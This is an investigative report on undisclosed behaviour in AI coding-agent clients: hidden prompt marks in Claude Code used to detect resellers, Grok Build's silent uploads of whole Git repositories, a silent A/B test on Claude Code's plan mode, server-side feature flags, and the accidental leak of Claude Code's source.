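Penligent defines a backdoor as a concealed mechanism that bypasses normal access controls or gives someone unauthorised access to a system, such as a secret administrator account or a hidden way to run commands from outside. The marking functions do not fit this definition. They read one environment variable and the time zone, compare them with two lists, and return a sentence. They accept no outside instructions, run no commands and open no files, so an attacker could not use them to get into a computer. Penligent also warns against confusing this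 code with separate vulnerabilities in Claude Code, some of which did allow attackers to run commands.

Antiy, which writes openly from the standpoint of China's national security interests, uses the term "backdoor risk". It rejects "spyware" because nobody has shown that the client took anything beyond the environment signals. It argues that the client has wide access to the user's machine, and that a vendor that hides one channel in such a program might hide a more harmful one. That is a fair worry about trusting Anthropic, but not about the marking code itself, which added nothing to Anthropic's existing power to run new code on most users' machines through automatic updates.

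"Spyware" is closer to the facts than "backdoor", because the client collected information about users and sent it without their knowledge, though it sent very little. Antiy notes that Anthropic's privacy policy already lists the time zone among the data the company collects automatically, but the policy does not explain that the client would classify the user's endpoint or write the result into the prompt. Schmalbach's preferred term, "covert route fingerprinting", and Khan's description, "a covert information channel embedded in system prompts", both describe what the code does without implying more.

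### Secrecy and the case for a documented field

Thereallo objected to Anthropic's method, not to its looking for resellers, and called the marks "not a malicious feature" but a "weird choice for a developer tool that asks for trust". The client could have sent the information in an explicit telemetry field, with documentation and an entry in the release notes. Thereallo also thought that the marks mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups, since a serious abuser could easily avoid them.

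Other users were unimpressed by the complaint. Agentpedia counted about 1,497 upvotes for the most popular Reddit thread, but its upvote ratio was only 0.73, which is low for a viral post. The top commenter dismissed the matter, saying that ordinary software collects far more. But a formal complaint on GitHub described the behaviour as "unacceptable without explicit disclosure and user consent".

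The main problem with Thereallo's proposal is that any reseller could have deleted a documented field, since resellers sit between the customer and Anthropic and can edit everything they forward. Penligent accepts that vendors need not publish every detection rule, because the details help abusers, but it objects to hidden marking on the user's own machine. Customers expect an online service to look privately for fraud in the traffic it receives, but here a program with wide access to their computers altered their requests in a way they could not easily see.

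Penligent's distinction seems right because a company's security team has to know what leaves its network, and it cannot filter or record a signal it has never heard of. Claude Code has a documented setting, DISABLE_TELEMETRY, for users who do not want to send usage data, and Penligent asks whether it also turned off the marks. None of the functions that Thereallo published checks that setting. Going by that code, a user who had opted out of telemetry but connected through a matching endpoint would still have sent marks.

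Secrecy also protected the method poorly. It depended on a one-byte key in a program that many outsiders take apart, and resellers had more reason than most to look inside. The secret lasted 89 days. According to Shihipar, Anthropic already had better protections by then, so by the end it was risking discovery for a measure it no longer needed.

Schmalbach suggests disclosing the kind of detection without the details. Anthropic could have stated in its documentation that prompts may include information about the route a request takes, while keeping the lists and the encoding secret. Some resellers would then have looked for the mark, but a company with a gateway in Shanghai could have asked Anthropic what its clients were sending.

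## Grok Build's upload of whole repositories

In July 2026, the client for Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was copying users' entire projects, including the history of every file, to storage that xAI controlled. It did this even when the user had asked for nothing that involved the files. On 12 July, cereblab published the evidence. About a day later, xAI stopped the uploads with a change on its own server, and within the week it had promised to delete the data and published the client's source code.

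Accounts of this case use several names for the company interchangeably. KQED (2026) reports that Elon Musk folded xAI into SpaceX in February and rebranded it as SpaceXAI in July. Its documentation now uses SpaceXSI.

### Two channels on one server

cereblab installed version 0.2.93 on a Mac and logged in with an ordinary consumer account. The account type matters because xAI handles business customers' data under different rules. The string search described earlier had turned up a component named "xai-data-collector", with separate source files for an upload queue, a storage client and a tracker of file access. For every request, the decrypting proxy logged the destination, the size and the server's status code.

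The client sent the conversation with the model to one address on an xAI server and files for storage to another on the same server. Much of the confusion about the case comes from mixing up these two channels.

Many developers keep passwords and access keys in a file called `.env`. cereblab's throwaway project had one containing an invented API key and an invented database password. When the agent read the file, the client sent its contents to the model in a 48,070-byte request, with both values in plain text. cereblab objected that the client had not redacted a file meant for secrets.

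The client also packed the same contents into an archive called "session_state", meant for the storage address. The evidence for this second copy is a little weaker, because cereblab copied the archive out of a local folder before the client could send it, and the log that includes the server's replies comes from a different run. The fake password was certainly in the archive and almost certainly reached xAI, since the server accepted every storage upload in that log.

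### 5.10 GiB against 192 KB

To find out how much the client would upload, cereblab ran it on projects of increasing size, filled with random data that compression cannot shrink. For a 64 MB project, the client sent a single request of about 50 MB. At roughly 600 MB, it sent dozens of 7.5 MB chunks, and at 3 GB it switched to 50 MB parts sent directly to Google's storage service. cereblab watched these runs live but saved the log only for the largest project.

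That project was 12 GB. The client sent 73 chunks of about 75 MB each, 5.10 GiB in total, before cereblab stopped the run, and the server returned status 200 for every chunk. In the same session the model channel carried 196,705 bytes (about 192 KB), so the upload was roughly 27,800 times larger. Five gigabytes of random data cannot be compressed into 192 KB, so the model cannot have received those files. The client was copying the project to storage by a route that did not involve the model.

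The 192 KB came from a session with hardly any task to measure. The session contained five requests to the model, and the server refused four of them because the free account had used up its allowance. cereblab had not recorded the prompt either. Many reports still took the 192 KB to be the amount that a coding task needed. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives it as what "the coding task required", as do TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* and IBTimes UK's *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Repositories*. Axios also puts the ratio at 26,000, apparently because it divided the rounded figures. The ratio would have been larger if the capture had run longer and much smaller if the project had been small.

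The client kept uploading the project while the model was not answering. Of the successful requests to the storage address, 76 came at or after the time the server began limiting model requests.

### The file that the agent never opened

The 12 GB run shows how much the client uploaded, but cereblab could not unpack those chunks to see their contents. The analyst therefore bought a paid account and used a real project, the code behind one of cereblab's own services. It contained a planted file with a unique marker inside, and the agent had no reason to open that file. The prompt was "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files."

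The client then sent 152,102 bytes to the storage address, and the server replied with 200. The upload was a Git bundle, a single file containing a project's files and its commit history. Anyone can recreate the repository from a bundle with one command. When cereblab did this with the captured upload, it recovered 47 files and four commits, including the planted file with its marker intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result with a bundle of 31,743 bytes.

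Git compresses the files inside a bundle, which may be why the text search in the earlier control run had found no marker.

Uploading the commit history is more serious than uploading only the current files. If a developer commits a database password by mistake and deletes it the next day, the password stays in the earlier commit, which the bundle includes. The Hacker News therefore advised Grok Build users to replace any credential that had ever been in a tracked file, even if they had since removed it.

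The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), from a machine-run site that audits AI news, points out that the capture does not show Grok disobeying an instruction. The instruction went to the model, which can decide whether to call a tool. Ordinary code in the client ran the upload regardless of what the model decided, so the model may have obeyed perfectly. This is arguably worse for users, because no wording of the prompt could have stopped the upload.

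### Other evidence for the uploads

cereblab's finding does not rest on one machine. The reader wetlink, who had matched the program's hash, found 339 entries in the client's own log for project snapshots that it had queued for upload. They came from four projects, and in one session the "project" was the user's entire home directory. The client took snapshots before and after each turn of the conversation. A queue entry is weaker evidence than a captured request, but it does show that the upload code ran on another computer in normal use. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* reports that two more users found what they believed were uploads of private repositories in their logs.

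A software security specialist called Hari also took the program apart. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash*, Hari saw it upload a complete codebase in a session where the model had called no tools, and described the component responsible as a "malware-like background code collector". The observation agrees with cereblab's, but the comparison with malware is Hari's judgement, and nothing in either analysis suggests that the component did anything except collect and upload.

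Neither test showed whether other agents do the same, and readers asked cereblab to find out. The Hacker News reports that in cereblab's later comparison, Claude Code and Codex uploaded no repository bundle. Gemini CLI uploaded none while idle, but its test on a realistic task ended early because the account ran out of quota. The Stochastic Parrot repeated the comparison in October with newer versions of the same three tools, running each three times. It planted markers in four places, then searched every request for the markers and for the signature of a Git bundle. It found neither. An archive compressed in some other format might have escaped that search, but the only large request outside the model channel was about 400 KB of usage metrics from Codex, which contained metric names and no file contents. The site says its findings apply only to one prompt, one machine and default settings.

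Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* compares the documentation of five products. It notes that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also uploads a whole project, in pieces, if the user turns on indexing, and that Cursor discards the text after turning it into embeddings (lists of numbers used for searching). According to Gergely's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Cursor instead computes the embeddings locally and sends only those. Cursor documents the feature and explains its purpose, whereas Grok Build's uploads were on by default and, as noted earlier, absent from the setup materials that cereblab checked.

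### What cereblab did not prove

cereblab's study ends with its own list of gaps. The most important is still that nothing in the captures reveals whether anybody at xAI trained a model on the code or looked at it.

Cereblab stopped the 12 GB upload at 5.10 GiB, so the test shows that uploads of several gigabytes succeed, but not that a project of that size arrives whole. A later test overwrote the log of the direct uploads to Google that cereblab saw with the 3 GB project. The evidence for the destination, a Google storage bucket called "grok-code-session-traces", therefore comes from the program's text and the metadata file described earlier. Cereblab also retracted its conclusion that the large uploads were failing.

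It is least clear whether the upload included files that the user had told Git to ignore, which cereblab did not test. The Hacker News says that an ignored file that was never committed stayed out of the bundle, as expected, because Git does not put untracked files in bundles. But the client's log also refers to snapshots named "before_codebase.tar.gz" and "after_codebase.tar.gz", and a tar archive can hold any file.

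Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who reported starting Grok Build in their home directory and watching it upload SSH keys (which give access to other computers), a password manager's database, documents, photos and videos. People rarely commit such files to Git, so if the report is accurate, the client could upload untracked files, at least in a folder that was not a normal repository. Nobody seems to have published a traffic capture that would confirm it.

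### Why "Improve the model" did not stop the upload

A user worried about privacy would probably look first at the "Improve the model" setting on Grok's website. cereblab had turned it off before the run that produced the first bundle, but the client still uploaded the repository.

When the client starts, it requests its settings from xAI's server. With "Improve the model" off, the reply still included "trace_upload_enabled: true" and "upload_enabled: true", along with a size limit of 1 GiB per file. The "Improve the model" setting covered whether xAI could use the data for training, and turning it off did not make the server instruct the client to stop uploading. xAI's privacy policy discloses that the company uses consumer data to improve its models and offers this opt-out, but it does not mention that the client copies whole repositories to a storage bucket.

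Several controls existed, and they governed different things. The table draws on cereblab's captures and on tests that wetlink and another developer, Dhravya, described in comments under the study.

| Control | Where it is | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | account settings on the Grok website | whether xAI may train on the data |
| `/privacy` | a command in the client | whether xAI keeps the user's code data |
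| `trace_upload_enabled` | xAI's server, which sends it to the client | whether the client uploads session records |
| `disable_codebase_upload` | the user's local configuration file, and later also xAI's server | whether the client uploads the whole project |

Only the last one directly blocked the copying of projects. When wetlink set it in the local file and then tried to force uploads on by other means, the client still skipped them. So a user of version 0.2.93 could have stopped the whole-project upload, but only by adding a line that few people knew about to a configuration file. cereblab had not found a setting that stopped it, even after a good deal of testing.

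### The switch on the server

The uploads stopped on 13 July. The Hacker News reports that cereblab ran the same 0.2.93 program six more times and saw no storage requests. The server's reply now contained "disable_codebase_upload: true" and "trace_upload_enabled: false". A developer named Peter Dedene got the same flag on another account. Since the program on cereblab's machine had not changed, xAI must have made the change remotely.

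That stopped the uploads quickly, without users having to install an update. An analysis of version 0.2.99 found the upload code still in the program and disabled only by the flag, so xAI could have turned the uploads on again in the same way. xAI did not announce the change in a security advisory or in its release notes.

The company instead wrote in posts on X that "no trace and code data is ever retained" for teams with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the vendor agrees not to store a customer's requests. It told other users to run `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete data the client had already synced.

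cereblab tested that command too and found that it changes what xAI keeps and does not block anything the client sends. Arize adds that the client went on uploading session records in full after the user had opted out. This is hard to reconcile with the six runs that produced no storage requests, unless the client used another route or xAI had given accounts different settings. Arize gives no date or version for the test. Accounts also differ on whether `/privacy` was new. cereblab and Arize describe it as an addition after the story broke, whereas Gergely complains that it had existed and that xAI had never told users about it.

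Musk promised on the same Monday that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". He also defended the practice, writing that retaining some data helps with debugging and that xAI always respects users' privacy settings.

xAI has not explained why it needed full repositories with their history. Debugging may well have been a reason, since snapshots of the project before and after each turn would let an engineer replay a session that went wrong. The snapshots would also make good training data, because they would pair each request with the code before and after the model's work.

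### Reports that went beyond the evidence

Like the ratio of 27,800 to 1, the finding about which files Grok Build uploaded grew in the retelling. Gergely, who writes a widely read newsletter for software engineers, states that Grok uploaded "every last file it could find in your local folder". The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* likewise reports that the tool uploaded all files in a directory. The captured bundles contain tracked files and their history, and the wider claim depends on user reports such as the one about the home directory. "Data breach" is also misleading, because it usually means that an intruder or another unauthorised person got hold of data, whereas here the vendor's own software sent the data to the vendor.

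Gergely also criticises xAI for sending `.env` files "unencrypted", but cereblab described them as "unredacted", meaning that their contents were not masked. The client encrypted its connection to the server, but how xAI protected the stored files is unknown.

IBTimes UK presents an answer by the Grok chatbot as confirmation of the uploads, but it adds nothing to the evidence. When a user on X asked about the uploads, Grok replied that the client had been sending "your full Git repo" and that "we" had disabled this after researchers reported it. The answer matches cereblab's findings, but a chatbot that can read public posts would give the same answer after reading about them. The company's own statements are a much better source.

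TNW writes that xAI had marketed Grok Build with the promise "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session", but it doesn't say where xAI made that promise, so the claim is hard to check. The promise would be false for any agent that uses a remote model, which makes it a strange one for a vendor to make, though it might describe a mode in which the model runs on the user's own computer.

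### The published source code

Sam Altman, chief executive of rival OpenAI, replied to Hari's post with one word, "concerning", which Musk often uses on X. According to Gergely, Musk answered a few hours later by committing to publish the client's code. SpaceXAI published its announcement, *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), on 15 July. It lists what the code covers, including the agent loop, the tools and the terminal interface, but does not mention the uploads.

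Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. One file still contains code for sending data to a Google storage bucket, but the function that would upload a session's records now always returns the error "session_state_upload_unavailable". xAI had disabled the upload in this version of the client, so changing settings on the server would not bring it back.

The release is little help in understanding what version 0.2.93 did. The Stochastic Parrot searched one version of the published code and found neither the setting "disable_codebase_upload" nor the phrase "git bundle". Before publishing the code, xAI had evidently removed or rewritten the part that copied whole projects. The repository began with a single commit, so outsiders cannot see when xAI added the feature or what its programmers wrote about it. cereblab's captures of the old program remain the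 best public record of what it did.

Vaughan (2026), in *Grok Build Goes Open Source*, also notes that the public repository is a copy that xAI updates from an internal one, that it accepts no outside contributions, and that its issue tracker is closed. CyberInsider's report that developers could now contribute improvements was therefore wrong. The release was also hasty. Gergely quotes an engineer, Elliot Arledge, who found that the project's tests failed to compile, with more than 190 errors. After repairs, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed.

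Musk's promise to invite outside reviewers to confirm that published code matches a running system was about the code of the social network X, according to Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. People who download a ready-made copy of Grok Build have to trust that it matches the published code. Users can instead compile it themselves and connect it to a model on their own hardware, so no code needs to leave the machine.

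### Whether xAI respected opt-outs

xAI issued its fullest statement on the affair alongside the release. Slashdot, relaying a report by The Register, quotes it as saying, "All users have always had the ability to disable data upload in the CLI", meaning the Grok Build command-line interface. xAI added that it had respected that choice. It acknowledged that during the early beta it had retained data by default for everyone without zero data retention, and said it had turned this off for all users from 12 July.

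cereblab's test seems to contradict the claim, since the client uploaded a repository with "Improve the model" turned off. But that setting is on the website, and xAI's claim concerns settings in the client. wetlink's tests support a narrow reading, because the line in the local configuration file did block project uploads in version 0.2.93. Users who had found that line did get what they asked for.

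xAI's statement is probably accurate for the few users who edited the configuration file, but misleading for everybody else. wetlink found two telemetry settings in the configuration guide that ships with the program, but those govern session records. wetlink did not say whether the guide also listed the setting for whole projects. A user who relied on the control that xAI displayed most prominently would still have had the project uploaded. Musk's claim that privacy settings are always respected is harder to defend, because most people would count "Improve the model" as a privacy setting.

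The statement also uses "data upload" and "data retention" interchangeably. The difference matters to developers whose contracts forbid sending source code to third parties. Once Grok Build uploads a client's code to xAI, the developer has broken such a contract, even if xAI deletes the code immediately.

xAI's admission does settle one question that the captures left open. By saying that it had retained data by default and would now delete it, xAI confirmed that it had kept at least some of what the client sent. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* notes that the company still did not specify whether this included repository contents, Git history or credentials, how many users were affected, or whether it would notify them.

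### Deletion, documentation and regulators

No outsider has verified the deletion. cereblab noted on 14 July that nobody had confirmed it was complete. TNW and Arize both pointed out that there had been no independent audit, and Axios said it was unclear how customers could check. No audit appears to have been published since. Checking would require access to xAI's storage, its backups and any copies made by employees or other systems, and an empty storage bucket would not show who had read the files before.

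The company updated its documentation later than its server. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the company's pages, dates a new section on Grok Build to 28 July, 16 days after cereblab's publication. The section is now part of SpaceXSI's *Security*, last updated on 10 October. According to the section, users without zero data retention can turn off the retention of code data through `/privacy` or `/settings`, and the client shows a screen asking permission to retain data "to improve the product and model".

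Asking first is an improvement on the July behaviour. The stated purpose also suggests that xAI sees code from users' sessions as useful for its models, though it does not show what xAI did with the earlier uploads. The section still describes what xAI keeps, not which files the client sends, so a user who wants to know that has to read the source code or record the traffic, much as cereblab did.

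No regulator is known to have acted on the uploads. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), states that the tool violated privacy and intellectual property rights. But an AI system wrote that summary, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry records press coverage and has no legal force.

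Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November under their consumer protection laws, as IBTimes UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports. Both lawsuits are about sexualised images that Grok generated, not Grok Build's uploads. Virginia's attorney general accused the company of giving false assurances that users' data would be safe, but that accusation concerns people with accounts on X.

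## Claude Code's unannounced experiment on plan mode

Anthropic can change installed copies of Claude Code from its server, just as xAI changed Grok Build to stop its uploads. In March 2026 a developer found that Anthropic had been using this ability to give users different versions of plan mode and record how they reacted.

This kind of experiment is called an A/B test. A company randomly divides its users into groups, called arms, gives each arm a different version of the product and compares the results. Users usually don't know they are taking part.

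### How plan mode works

In plan mode, Claude studies the project and writes a plan of the changes it intends to make, which the user can approve or send back. According to Anthropic, Claude cannot edit files until the user accepts the plan, so the review happens "when changing course is still a matter of editing a document".

Ronacher (2025) found that plan mode consists mostly of prompt text. When the user enters plan mode, the client adds a prompt that encourages the model to write its plan to a file. When the user leaves, the client reads that file from disk and the agent starts working from it. Ronacher could find no other enforcement. This finding may apply only to writing the file, in which case it does not conflict with Anthropic's description, or Anthropic may have tightened the feature since. The prompt largely determines what a plan looks like, so Anthropic can change every user's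 plans by editing a few sentences.

Some developers depend heavily on these plans. In *How I Use Claude Code*, Tane (2026) never lets Claude write code until Tane has reviewed and approved a written plan, and calls this separation of planning from coding "the single most important thing I do".

### What the decompiled client contained

On 14 March 2026, ramoz complained on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that Claude Code's plans had become worse over the previous week (*Please do not A/B test my workflow*, 2026). ramoz was building a program to display the plans, and decompiled the client to find out why they had changed.

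The first version of the post described an experiment called "tengu_pewter_ledger". ramoz later removed the details, but *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* had reported them. The experiment had four arms, named null, trim, cut and cap. "Null" was presumably the control, with the prompt unchanged, and the other three made plans progressively shorter. The strictest, "cap", told the model to write no more than 40 lines, with no context section, no background and no prose paragraphs. If a plan was still too long, "cap" told the model to "delete prose, not file paths".

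A plan for a small change can fit in forty lines. Anthropic's example of a good plan, for a page where insurance customers can check their claims, has about a dozen lines of text. The ban on background and prose probably did more harm than the length limit. A list of file paths shows where Claude will make changes but not why it chose that approach, and a reviewer needs the reasons to notice that the approach is wrong.

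When a user left plan mode, the client reported the length of the plan, whether the user had approved it, and which arm of the experiment the user was in. The news report concluded that Anthropic was measuring whether shorter plans led to faster approvals. The code only partly supports that conclusion, because it shows what the client recorded but not what Anthropic wanted to learn.

ramoz's evidence had another gap. The program contained the instructions for all four arms, so finding "cap" there did not prove that ramoz had been given it. The decline in the plans suggested it, but plans also vary with the task and the model.

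### The reply from Anthropic

An Anthropic employee took responsibility for the test in the Hacker News discussion and said that the plan mode prompt had hardly changed since the Claude 3 models, though newer models needed much less direction. The hypothesis was that shorter plans would produce similar results and let people work longer before reaching their usage limits. ramoz and a few thousand others had received the strictest version. Early results showed little effect on usage limits, so the employee had ended the experiment.

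The evidence here is stronger than in most of these cases because the person responsible gave the reason in the discussion of the post. It is still one employee's account, and Anthropic has not published the results.

The account is plausible, though. Shorter plans would save users some of their allowance and Anthropic some computing, so the change could have been meant to help both. The small effect is also easy to believe. In *I Reverse-Engineered Claude Code. Here's What Anthropic Isn't Telling You*, vijaychauhanseo recorded a request of 115,422 bytes for a prompt that said only "hello world". Cutting a hundred lines from a plan might save about 6,000 bytes, which is little compared with everything else the client sends.

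ramoz revised the post in fairness to Anthropic. The earlier version had included the lines "This isn't a consumer app. Stop treating it like one." The author has since written that A/B testing is not inherently wrong, and according to a summary of the post, ramoz still objects to silent tests on a service that people pay for.

### Whether Anthropic should have announced it

The case for Anthropic is that product experiments are ordinary. One commenter under ramoz's post wrote that a big technology company runs around 10,000 at once, testing everything from the wording of buttons to entirely new features, and that focus groups can't provide nearly as much information. In the same way, an Anthropic engineer had an idea about an old prompt, tried it on a small share of users and dropped it when it didn't help. Announcing the test could also have biased the results, since people who know they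 are getting the short plans may judge them more harshly.

Another commenter, who said they worked at such companies, said more than 90% of experiments serve short-term revenue, with unknown effects on usability. Nobody can check either commenter's figure.

The objection is stronger for a coding agent than for most software, because the experiment changed plan mode, the user's main means of control. Netflix can test thumbnails without much harm, but a developer who gets a worse plan may approve a worse design and then blame the model or their own instructions. Two people on the same team could also receive different plans without knowing it, and neither could find out why except by doing what ramoz did.

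The commenter SlinkyOnStairs added that silent tests spoil any attempt to measure how well Claude Code works in an organisation, since a bad result might only mean that Anthropic had put the team in the wrong test group. This is slightly overstated, because a study with many users could average over the groups. But most companies evaluating a tool have only a handful of developers and a few weeks.

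The logged data could also have misled Anthropic. A user might approve a terse plan quickly because it is clear, or because it contains nothing specific enough to object to. In the second case, the harm appears later, when the code turns out wrong. Another commenter made a similar point, saying that a hypothetical test for whichever version raises a customer's profit might favour advice to cut maintenance, with the damage appearing only after the test had ended.

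The commenter krisbolton called the complaint about "silent experimentation" excessive but said a large loss of effectiveness would be unacceptable. That seems about right on the severity of the test, but it does not settle whether Anthropic should have told users. Anthropic could easily have announced that it was testing the length of plans, without revealing who was in which group, and let people opt out. Enough users would have stayed for a valid comparison. Anthropic could at least argue that disclosing the marks in the date sentence would help resellers avoid detection, but that argument does not apply here because nobody was trying to evade a test of plan length.

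### What the server can change after installation

The experiment depended on remote configuration, which several outsiders have since documented in more detail. vijaychauhanseo ran version 2.1.85 with a fake access key and a local server in place of Anthropic's. Before the user typed anything, the client tried to fetch a list of blocked plugins from GitHub, and information about the user's organisation and its available features from an address on Anthropic's server ending in "claude_cli/bootstrap". Setting a custom endpoint did not redirect either request.

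The flags come through GrowthBook, a platform for feature flags and A/B tests, and the client saves their values in a file in the user's home directory. In version 2.0.29, the older release that vijaychauhanseo also read, a similar platform called Statsig delivered them from a server run by Anthropic. CplusHua, in *Claude Code Feature Flags Dumper*, published a script that fetches flags from the current service and lists 178 of them. That is far fewer than the 784 names counted earlier, probably because most of those only label telemetry.

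CplusHua also found that the client identifies the device, the account and the organisation when it requests its flags. The server determines the values, so Anthropic can give two colleagues different settings or apply one setting to a whole company.

The flags control very different things, as the table shows.

| What the server could change | Found by | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| the instructions for writing plans | ramoz | March 2026 |
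| whether requests ask for the model's reasoning to be redacted | *How Claude Code actually works* | 2.1.81 |
| whether the client stops sending requests to a particular model | vijaychauhanseo | 2.0.29 |
| the oldest version that the client may run | vijaychauhanseo | 2.0.29 |

Rakutko's *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions* examined a version from after the accidental release of the source code in March. Rakutko found that one flag could send some telemetry to Datadog, an outside monitoring company, though this was off by default. Another could turn on more detailed telemetry unless the user had explicitly set a variable to prevent it. The server could not make the client log the text of users' prompts, because only a variable on the user's own machine controlled that, but an automatic update could remove this limit.

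vijaychauhanseo makes too much of the switch that blocks a model. It applied to people paying through an access key and exempted subscribers, and the audit concludes that Anthropic could silence the first group and not the second. But Anthropic's server answers every request from both groups and can refuse any of them. The exemption in the client guarantees subscribers nothing.

### Claims about a remote instruction channel

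Antunovic goes further in *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, writing that the client puts whatever the startup request returns into the system prompt, refreshes its flags about every 60 seconds, and applies changes to sessions already running. The article includes no code or recorded traffic to support these claims. It also promotes Antunovic's own product, a code checker advertised as having no such channel.

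The plan mode experiment partly justifies the worry, since a value from Anthropic's server did change the instructions the model received. But the server only had to choose among texts already in the program, so ramoz could read every version of the instructions and lacked only the server's choice of version. If the server can also send new text, as Antunovic claims, reading the program would not reveal everything the model might be told. An analyst could test this by recording the server's reply at startup and checking whether its contents appear in the next request to the model.

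Anthropic's *Environment variables* confirms that Claude Code turns some features on through flags it fetches from Anthropic, and lists what users lose without them, including Remote Control and a tool for consulting a second model. Claude Code skips the fetch for customers who use it through services such as Amazon Bedrock. The section on flags does not give a refresh interval or describe experiments.

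Changes do not always take effect at once. In the first session after an installation, or after an upgrade that adds a feature, the feature can be missing until the next session because the client is still fetching the flags. So at least some flags take effect only after a restart, although others might change during a session.

Anthropic's *Data usage* page describes the telemetry that Claude Code sends by default, including "usage patterns", and how to turn it off. A report on whether a user approved a plan arguably falls under that description. But the page gives no indication that Anthropic might change the product for some users to compare their reactions.

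### Opting out

The news report on ramoz's post said that users had no way to opt out. The experiment had no setting of its own, but users could probably have turned off the flags as a whole. Rakutko found soon afterwards that two variables turned off GrowthBook along with telemetry. A user who had set one of them in March would probably have received the ordinary plan prompt, unless the client kept using a saved value, though few users would have thought of turning off telemetry to get longer plans.

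On 6 November 2026, almost eight months after the post, Anthropic added the variable CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS. It stops the client from fetching flags without turning off telemetry, so every flag keeps its built-in default. Anthropic has not connected it with ramoz's complaint. The documentation also lists DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK, which also stops the client from fetching flags, so the new variable may not be the first of its kind.

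Turning off flags is still a blunt way to avoid experiments, because the same flags deliver ordinary features and Anthropic offers no option to decline only the tests. The November release also changed auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The mode is now stricter for people who turn off flags or telemetry. If Anthropic's server cannot check an action, the client asks the user or refuses, where it used to fall back on a classifier built into the program. Users can restore the old behaviour with another variable.

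### How long a finding lasts

The employee could end the test without a new release, so ending it would not have changed the file ramoz had opened. The file would still have contained the four arms, the 40-line limit and the code that reported the user's arm, even though Claude would have gone back to writing normal plans.

An analyst in the control arm could just as easily have made the opposite mistake, finding the plan prompt unchanged in a week of recorded traffic and assuming it was unchanged for everyone, while a few thousand other people were getting the short version. Comparing releases would have missed the difference too. Flags that Anthropic sets when it builds the program are easier to analyze, since everyone with the same file has the same values.

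Paixão and colleagues tested a fresh installation of each release, which makes the runs comparable. But a new installation may not have its flags yet, and Anthropic's release notes indicate that clients connected through a gateway don't fetch them. The recorded prompts may therefore represent the built-in defaults better than what long-standing users received. An analyst who wants to describe a real user's session should also save the file of flag values.

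Documented settings also change. Rakutko searched the program for DO_NOT_TRACK, a variable people set to ask programs not to collect data about them, and did not find it. Anthropic's documentation now lists it among the variables that stop flag fetching. Rakutko may well have been right about the version examined, but the finding no longer holds.

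## What the accidental release of Claude Code's source showed

On 31 March 2026, just over two weeks after ramoz decompiled the client to explain the shorter plans, outsiders could read Claude Code's original source without decompiling it, because Anthropic had published it by mistake. The release is a useful check on reverse engineering because it shows how much people missed when they read the minified bundle.

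### How the source got out

At that time, the npm package for Claude Code contained one large JavaScript file. Version 2.1.88 also contained a 59.8 MB source map, a debugging file that links bundled code back to its readable source. The map referred to a ZIP archive of the complete source on Anthropic's cloud storage, and InfoQ (2026) reports that anybody could download it. According to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), such maps also hold the full text of the original files, which would explain the size. Either way, readers could get the source without a password or a break-in.

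Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, pointed out the file on X at 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained*. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's count of almost 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Within hours, people had made thousands of copies, far more than Anthropic's later copyright notices could remove. Anthropic had made nearly the same mistake in February 2025, presumably in the early release where Reid Barber found source maps.

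Some accounts blame the leak on a bug in Bun, the tool that Anthropic uses to build the client. Crosley (2026), in *What the Claude Code Source Leak Reveals*, states this as fact, and AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source* offers it as a possibility. AkitaOnRails quotes a denial from Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who said that the bug affects a development server for websites, which Claude Code does not use. Sumner has an interest in the matter, since Anthropic owns Bun, but his explanation is specific enough for others to check. It also fits a post on X by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, in which he blamed the process and not any one employee. ITPro's article on the post takes its title from it, *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*.

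The error was ordinary. Bun produces source maps by default, so somebody has to turn them off or tell npm to leave out files ending in ".map". Paz, quoted in Fortune (2026), suspected that an employee had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards did not include a check for stray source maps.

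### Anthropic's statement and the packaging changes

In a statement to VentureBeat and other outlets, Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and that it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. AkitaOnRails called the description technically true but said the result was the same.

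Anthropic at first only marked version 2.1.88 of the package as "deprecated", with the message "Unpublished", as the commenter foob noticed on Hacker News. Deprecating a version warns users but leaves its files available to download. Under npm's rules, a publisher cannot normally withdraw a version that other packages depend on, and another commenter counted at least 231 that depended on Claude Code. The version later disappeared, probably because npm's staff removed it by hand, as they sometimes do on request.

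After the leak, Cherny wrote that the team had made "a few improvements to the automation" and that a couple more were coming, but the passages ITPro quotes don't describe them. Anthropic also advised users to switch from npm to its native installer, according to Hindustan Times. On 17 April the npm package began installing the native program. The timing suggests a connection with the leak, though Anthropic may have planned the switch anyway. The native program still contains the minified JavaScript.

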